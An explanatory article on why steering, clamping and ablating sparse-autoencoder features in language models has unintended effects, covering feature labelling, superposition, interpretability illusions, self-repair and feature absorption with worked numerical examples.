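# Why intervening on interpretable features inside language models has unintended effects

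## What features are and how researchers intervene on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those layers compute. They have found directions in a model's internal activity that seem to represent concepts a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. They can strengthen or remove such a direction while the model runs, which changes the text it produces. Part of the appeal is safety, since a developer who could reduce deception directly would not need to retrain the model. In practice, changing the strength of a clearly named direction often has unintended effects on other behaviour, and a change that works on one prompt may fail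 on the next.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

For each token, each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation at that layer and position. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers work on a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so a change made halfway through the model passes into all the later layers.

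The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and packing many directions into the space at almost right angles to one another. The evidence for this is indirect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that it consists mainly of the success of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for such directions.

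A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their widths, meaning the number of features in the dictionary, were about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. For an activation h, the encoder computes the strength of each feature i, and the decoder adds the features back together:

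fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The encoder direction eᵢ and the bias bᵢ determine when a feature is active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Each active feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction dᵢ to the reconstructed activation ĥ, which also includes a constant b₀. If every decoder direction has length one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h), which penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity.

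In a toy example, the activation is h = (3, 1), the SAE has three features, and b₀ = 0.

| Feature | Encoder direction | Bias | Strength | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.6, 1.2), leaving an error of (0.4, −0.2) that no feature accounts for. Real SAEs also leave an error. In the Claude SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Feature A's encoder and decoder directions also differ, so a label based on when A fires, which depends on the encoder, may not describe the effect of an intervention, which changes the activations along the decoder direction.

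The features researchers find depend on the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as well as the model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of the same model. The smallest had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features come without names. Researchers find out what a feature responds to by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages that activate the feature most strongly. For one feature in the largest Claude SAE, nearly all of these passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues named it after the bridge. The feature activated more weakly on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the feature's description fit the text for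 roughly 1,000 activations, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean fit). Strong activations scored high, and weak ones scored lower.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have it write a short description. Auditors then rely on that description when they inspect or steer the model being studied (Karne, 2026, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*). To test the description, researchers give it to a second language model, which has to predict the feature's activations on new text (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*).

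*Group-SAE* (2024) uses two versions of this test. In detection scoring, the second model identifies which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing it identifies which tokens do. For comparison, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.54 for detection and 0.55 for fuzzing on an SAE with random, untrained weights. It also found that labels scored significantly better when the labelling model had examples from the whole range of activation strengths instead of only the strongest ones. A label written from only the strongest examples may fit the feature's weaker activations badly.

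Labels for the same feature can also disagree. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, lists both "specific Arabic characters or letters" and "Apostles, forwards, adolescents" as automatic labels for a single feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Two different language models wrote the labels, using different methods. A user who saw only one label would expect something quite different from the feature than a user who saw only the other.

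### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of some direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the steering vector and α the steering coefficient, which sets how far the push goes. The model's weights stay as they were. Researchers often take d from a feature's decoder direction, but they can also build it without an SAE, as a difference of means. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, record the activation for each, and average the differences:

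d = (1/P) Σᵢ [h(sᵢ⁺) − h(sᵢ⁻)]

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, for instance, paired "He ran home" with "She ran home" to get a gender direction. They used at least 30 such pairs for each concept and scaled the resulting vector to length one. The vector also includes any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts.

It is unclear whether features or difference-of-means vectors steer better. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had already steered Claude successfully and built a difference-of-means vector for each from only a few examples. Two of these vectors steered about as well as the features, and the other five produced nothing useful. This was a weak test, because the features were already known to work and the researchers tuned the strengths by hand, judging the outputs by eye. They thought that vectors built from more examples might match or beat the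 features.

Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value c regardless of the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, changed the one feature's strength in the reconstruction, put the error back untouched, and ran the later layers on the result. They did this at every token position. Written out, with a decoder direction of length one, the operation is

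h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

so clamping is also an addition along the decoder direction, but with a coefficient that varies from token to token. In the toy case feature A has strength 2. Clamping it to 10 adds 8 × (0.8, 0.6) and moves the activation from (3, 1) to (9.4, 5.8). On a token where A was silent, the same clamp would add 10 × (0.8, 0.6), whereas plain steering with α = 8 adds the same amount everywhere. If one runs the encoder again on (9.4, 5.8), feature B comes out at 1.8 instead of 1, although the clamp was only ever meant for A.

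Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero. Removing A from the toy activation leaves (1.4, −0.2). A researcher who fed the later layers only the reconstruction without A, which is (1, 0), would delete the error along with the feature and could not tell which deletion changed the output. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by keeping the error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead compare reconstructions with and without the feature.

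Researchers choose the strength of an intervention largely by trial and error. In the Claude experiments, interesting results usually required values above the feature's maximum on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while the experimenter changes only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times, the model's output typically became nonsensical and might repeat a single token indefinitely. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article on why Anthropic's best-known steering demonstration succeeded when results elsewhere were poor, reports that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activation, that only a narrow range around it was usable, and that clamping worked better than adding.

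For that demonstration, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours in May 2024 to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge. In the underlying research, clamping the feature at ten times its maximum activation led the model to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic called the intervention "precise, surgical", which was true of the change to the activations. The change in behaviour was much broader, since replies to most questions began to mention the bridge even when it wasn't relevant.

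### What a good label leaves open

A feature's label, even one with a high score, is not enough to tell whether the feature fires on every instance of its concept, whether changing it has the expected effect, or whether that effect holds on new prompts. Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others.

Activating examples show only where a feature fired, not the relevant text it missed. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that seemed highly specific to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. But in five of the random examples they inspected, the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). A different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Ablating the first feature alone would therefore leave part of the model's representation of Arabic intact.

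Karne tested the same weakness across languages, with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne picked features of the model Gemma-3-27B that had content labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times more often than on an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times more often on Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne notes that the fourfold figure is an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian. Karne also counted a feature as firing only if it was active on the sentence's last token. The comparison between scripts is more informative because it changes only the letters.

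Tian and colleagues define feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its activating examples. Other researchers use "sensitivity" for how strongly a model's outputs respond to a change in its activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measure how much next-token probabilities change when they perturb activations along a direction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure how far they can rotate an activation towards a direction before a late layer reacts. A feature could score high on Tian and colleagues' measure and low on the others, or the reverse. From here on, "sensitivity" refers only to Tian and colleagues' measure.

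A feature's firing does not show that it affects the model's output. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and its objective does not account for how later layers use those features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond consistently to something yet have no function. When they ablated every active feature on two prompts, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and the effect of removing it was only 0.12.

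Their work on a "code error" feature is an example of this additional evidence. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These tests showed roughly what the feature responded to. To test how it affected the model's output, they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, the model printed the answer that correct code would have given.

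Clamping a feature to the same value can have a different effect when the prompt changes. When the researchers added one more Python input marker to the end of the faulty-code prompt and kept the clamp at −5, the model rewrote the function without the bug instead of printing the answer. They describe this behaviour as somewhat delicate. Testing a few chosen prompts can prove that a feature is able to change the output, but not how often it will. Anthropic later described its early steering experiments as qualitative and left open whether steering reliably changes behaviour on quantitative evaluations.

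## How a change along one direction reaches other features and outputs

Steering, clamping and ablation all move an activation along one decoder direction. The effects are hard to predict because every later layer works on the whole activation, including the features that nobody meant to change.

### Overlapping directions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so some features must overlap, and measuring one also picks up part of another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference.

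Suppose two features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, so their dot product, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding 5d₁ to the activation also raises its component along d₂ by 5 × 0.6 = 3. If that component was 0 before, and a later unit fires whenever it exceeds 2, the unit now fires even though the researcher meant to change only the first feature. Adding 3d₁ would have raised the component by only 1.8, which is too little to activate the unit.

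*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap like this as the harmful kind, since it makes absent features look present. Directions that point away from each other also matter when intervening on a model, because a push along one can erase the feature stored along the other. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

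Two features stored as an opposite pair share a single line, with feature 1 represented by positive numbers and feature 2 by negative ones. A ReLU can recover either feature as long as the two don't occur together. If feature 2 has strength 3, the activation is −3. Adding 5 to strengthen feature 1 changes the activation to 2, so a later layer would detect a weak feature 1 and no feature 2.

Elhage and colleagues explain that a model can usefully represent more features than it has dimensions because sparse features rarely interfere with one another and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. Steering can undermine both conditions because it often adds the same direction at every token, and at strengths that ordinary text never produces.

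In a large model, any one overlap is likely to be much smaller than 0.6. For two random directions in n dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/√n. The residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the typical cosine is 1/48, and a push of 100 along one direction moves the reading along another by about 2. But the push moves tens of thousands of readings at once. Hoang and colleagues used SAEs with 65,536 features on this model. If the feature directions were random, and each feature switched on once its reading had risen by 2, chance overlap alone would switch on about 11,000 features.

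| Size of push | Typical change in another feature's reading | Features switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | about 4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | about 1,800 |
| 100 | 2.1 | about 11,000 |

Doubling the push from 25 to 50 multiplies the number of affected features by more than 400, because most readings stay below the threshold until the push is large. This calculation is idealised, since training may place related features close together and keep others apart, real thresholds differ from feature to feature, and an SAE's features are only estimates of whatever the model uses. The table shows how side effects might grow with strength, but it doesn't give a count for any actual model.

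Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition directly only in toy networks, and they thought it very unclear what would generalise to real ones. But some of an SAE's directions must overlap whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true, because 65,536 directions can't all be at right angles in 2,304 dimensions.

### Detecting a feature and writing it

The first example assumed that the later unit measures the activation along d₂, but it might use a different direction, such as e₂ = (0, 1.25). This vector has a dot product of 1 with d₂ and 0 with d₁, so a unit that used it would not react to the push along d₁. The matching detector for feature 1 is e₁ = (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. It points about 37 degrees away from d₁. When features overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature generally differs from the direction that writes it into the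 activation. This is one reason to give an SAE separate encoder and decoder directions.

Detectors can cancel each other's features exactly only when there are no more features than dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, detectors have to rely on few features being active at once. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that exploit sparsity need a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. Some leakage between features is therefore likely wherever a later layer reads them with a simple linear map.

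A feature's label is therefore based on the encoder, but steering uses the decoder. Hoang and colleagues note that researchers who select features by their activation patterns can miss ones that would produce the desired output. They cite earlier work that distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces.

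A well-fitting label does not prove that the model uses the direction. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. An SAE's encoder and decoder differ by design, but it is unclear how much this difference contributes to a typical side effect, because steering experiments usually measure the combined effect of all mechanisms.

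### The same push in different contexts

Even if the overlaps between features were fixed, the effect of a push would still depend on the prompt. Let φ(h) be the strength of some later feature when the activation at the steered layer is h. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the change caused by a small push of size α along d as

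Δu = φ(h + αd) − φ(h) ≈ α ∇φ(h) · d

The gradient ∇φ(h) gives the rate at which the later feature changes as the activation moves in each direction. A push along d has a large effect on the feature if d lines up with this gradient, and almost none if d is at right angles to it. The same approximation applies to logits, with one gradient for each possible next token. In a transformer, the gradient depends on h, and therefore on all the text so far, whereas in a purely linear model it would be the same for every prompt.

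We can show this with a single ReLU unit by pushing along d₁ again, using the unit from the first example, φ(h) = ReLU(d₂ · h − 2).

| Activation before the push | Reading along d₂ | Output of the unit | Push of 1: estimated change | Push of 1: actual change | Push of 5: estimated change | Push of 5: actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

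The small push raises the unit's output at (1, 3), where the unit is already active, but has no effect at (1, 0), where the unit is below its threshold. A researcher who tested only (1, 0) would conclude that the intervention does not affect this unit.

Duan describes the approximation as "motivational only" and uses it to choose which properties of a feature might predict side effects, such as how crowded its decoder direction is. The dependence on context is still certain, because the model is nonlinear. Hoang and colleagues note that the decoder direction determines the immediate change to the activation but not how that change spreads through later layers. When they removed the same feature in many contexts, they rarely found a consistent effect on the logits.

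### Activations the model does not normally produce

The table also shows the linear estimate failing at (1, 0), where it predicts no change from a push of 5. The gradient describes only points close to the activation, and this push goes past the threshold. Larger pushes cross more thresholds, so a test at low strength doesn't reliably predict the effects at high strength.

The size of a steering vector matters even when it doesn't overlap with other features, because transformers normalise the residual stream. They divide it by a factor proportional to its length before computing the logits, and usually before each layer as well. Rushing and Nanda (2024) remark in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that interpretability researchers often treat this normalisation as a technicality. Suppose a steering vector is at right angles to the activation and half as long, which is about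 the strength that *The Eiffel Tower Llama* found best. Adding it makes the activation 12% longer, so normalisation shrinks the contribution of everything else in the activation by about 11%. A steering vector as long as the activation would shrink that contribution by 29%.

Strong interventions can also produce activations unlike any that the model computes on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions published experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. But an activation can be abnormal without containing any extreme value. If the normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 41% further from the centre than the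 edge is.

Grant and colleagues compared normal activations with those produced by three common methods. The first added the difference between two mean activations. The second replaced activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, without steering. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns one or more directions such that swapping the activations' values along them between two prompts changes the answer as intended. For all three methods, the resulting distribution differed more from that of normal activations than one sample of normal activations differed from another.

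This is direct evidence that interventions create unnatural activations, but not that those activations do harm. If a change lies entirely in directions that later layers do not use, the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues contrast such harmless changes with what they call pernicious ones, which activate a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

In one example of a pernicious case, the outputs of three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none of them. Adding the difference-of-means vector from B to A changes the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, as intended. However, the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no ordinary input of either class activates.

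Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a number v that depends on the context. With the altered activation, the network still outputs A when v is below 0.75, but outputs C when v is above that. Without the intervention, it would not output C until v reached 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a low v would see only the intended effect.

They built this network by hand, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. They also trained small networks on synthetic data, fitted directions with DAS on some classes, and tested them on others. Directions whose interventions produced activations further from normal ones were less accurate on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. In language models, the evidence of harm from strong interventions is mostly behavioural. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language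 Models* (Braun, 2025) cites earlier findings that high steering strengths can degrade the quality of a model's text, and Templeton and colleagues got nonsense from Claude when they set a feature to around 100 times its maximum. Neither result shows which mechanism was responsible.

### Interventions that succeed by an unused route

An unused pathway can mislead researchers about where a model represents a concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which runs the model on prompt B but takes the part of the activation along one direction v from prompt A:

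h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

If changing an activation along a direction v makes the output match prompt A, that does not prove that v carries the information that differs between the prompts. One counterexample is a network that returns its input x. It computes a hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then the output 2h₂ + h₃. The first hidden unit has no influence on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

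Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what input 5 produces, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The difference in the first unit between the two runs determines the size of the patch. The patch also changes the second unit, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

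Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the units' roles in such a small network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden activations would swap them. They therefore looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete a sentence containing two names, one of them repeated, with the name that had appeared only once. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that the model relies on the positions of the names, and that one particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons within a transformer layer, contributes very little.

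They used DAS to find a direction in this MLP and measured how much patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a reduction above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
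| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, as expected from the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, and they argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. This is somewhat reassuring for SAE steering, which usually acts on the residual stream. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even this direction had a larger effect than patching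 the whole residual stream.

Researchers disagree about how often the illusion occurs. Makelov and colleagues expect it to be common in MLP layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* also reports a reply from Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they did not change ordinary behaviour, and Liu and Chen could turn them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", DAS trained on the altered models readily found the planted pathways. For the pathways that drove individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them.

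Two standard measures of distance from normal activations did not reliably detect interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task. These interventions were often closer to normal activations than those that worked properly. Keeping a steered activation close to the normal range therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is using its normal mechanism.

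The problem looked much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, because their test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

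Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may be satisfied with an intervention that works through a pathway ordinary text never activates. But tests on ordinary text provide little evidence about that pathway, so there is less reason to expect the effect to hold on new prompts.

### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

Ablating part of a model can change the output less than that part's contribution would suggest, because later layers make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On each of 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, they replaced the output of a single attention layer, which moves information between token positions, with its output from a different prompt.

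In one study, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the model's preferred token by less than the layer's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to that logit without going through later layers. The drop would be expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later computation. But after the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lowered the logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

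Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models and on general text. They measured it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

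Some of this repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they consider the figure rough.

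Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier attention head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

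The amount of repair varied just as widely. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had favoured the correct token made the model favour that token more. In the same way, an ablation meant to weaken a behaviour could strengthen it.

Researchers have observed self-repair directly, but in experiments on whole layers and attention heads. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers restore missing features as well as logits. The normalisation effect should also apply to SAE features, because the arithmetic is the same for anything whose removal shortens the residual stream vector. If the other kinds of repair also apply to features, a feature whose ablation seems to have no effect may still matter in the intact model.

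## Testing whether a feature fires on text like its own examples

Ablating a feature can only change the output on text where the feature fires, because an inactive feature has no contribution to remove. How much text an ablation can affect therefore depends on how often the feature fires when its concept is present, and the feature's activating examples can't show that frequency.

### Searching a corpus for text that a feature misses

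One way to test a feature is to find text about its concept without using the feature itself. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson did this for four features that Templeton and colleagues had labelled in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, they had a later Claude model rate the concept's relevance to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets.

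The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. The other three features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, even those with high ratings. One passage explained why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system. Claude rated it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain-science feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The tourist feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat.

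These features were within roughly the top 10% of the SAE's features for responding to their concepts, so the researchers had not simply picked bad ones. The labels may be part of the problem, since "transit infrastructure" is broad and a feature that stands for something narrower will miss much of what the label covers. Other features fired on some of the missed text, including one that responded near the word "brain" where the brain-science feature often did not. Anthropic presented this work as preliminary, and the method can't distinguish a feature that misses its concept from a label that is too broad.

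### Writing new text from the feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the label out of the test. Their method has four steps:

1. They run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten of these are the strongest examples, and the other five are a sample weighted towards stronger activations. Each snippet contains the activating token and up to ten tokens on either side.
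2. They give the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, with the activating tokens marked. It writes ten new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary only in the ways the snippets vary.
3. They run the new texts through the original model and its SAE and record whether the feature fires on each.
4. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires, so a feature that fires on eight out of ten scores 0.8.

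They had also tried giving GPT-4.1-mini an automatic label for the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it. They think the labels were sometimes too general.

Their main test used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. The SAE has about 1 million features and takes the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 as input. They drew 10,000 features at random, and 2,061 of them passed the filters described below.

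Most of these features scored well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features whose labels fit this well failed to fire on at least half of the test texts. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

A score from ten texts is imprecise. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. The same feature would score 0.2 or less in under one of 10,000 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

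Problems with the generated texts may also explain some low scores. Eight of the clearly interpretable features scored zero. For three of them, Tian and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1-mini began its texts with the words that should have activated the feature. A feature can respond only to the current token and those before it, so these texts gave it almost no context. About 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the intended word. Features failed to fire on these texts more often than on others, but still fired on most of them.

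To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written good imitations, human annotators compared another text with a feature's real examples and rated how well it matched them. They did not know where the text came from.

| Source of the text | Number of texts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this feature, which did not fire on it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Another real example | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
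| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The gap between 79% and 83% is tiny for samples of this size. One different rating among the 24 real examples would have closed it. The annotators rated only one of the 62 silent texts as unrelated. The blinding was important because one author helped with the ratings. All the features in this check had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, so the check supports the low scores that readers are most likely to doubt, those of features with good labels.

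### Wider SAEs

Tian and colleagues found that features are less sensitive on average in wider SAEs. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. At any width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher average sensitivity. Both trends remained after they reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs, on both Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

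These averages cover only the features that passed two filters. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 snippets, and it had to fire again on at least 90% of those snippets after the researchers shortened them. A feature that doesn't fire on its own shortened examples may depend on text from further back, so its failure to fire on a short new text would prove little. The filters removed 51% of the features at width 65,000 and 79% at width 1 million.

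The figure for the widest SAEs therefore comes from about a fifth of their features, probably the simpler ones. In the smaller SAEs, removing features that failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to features that really miss their concept and how much is due to missing context. Sensitivity declined with SAE width at every cutoff the researchers tried.

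### Feature absorption

A general feature can have low sensitivity because a more specific feature fires instead on some of the text where the general one should fire. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and show that it results from the way SAEs are trained.

Suppose a model represents mathematics with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the topic is algebra. Text about geometry then has the activation (1, 0), and text about algebra has (1, 1), because algebra is part of mathematics. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. But it could also give the algebra feature the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two, and learn a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra.

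| Text | Activation | Separate features: maths | Separate features: algebra | With absorption: maths | With absorption: algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Algebra | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but on algebra the strengths add up to 2 with separate features and 1.41 with absorption. Training penalises total strength, so it favours absorption. A researcher who read the maths feature's activating examples would find geometry, calculus and statistics, label the feature "mathematics", and have no reason to notice that algebra was missing.

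Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in small SAEs trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

For real models, the researchers studied spelling because the right answer is known for every word. One SAE feature for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead. Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other feature. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", so the "short" feature was carrying the information about the first letter.

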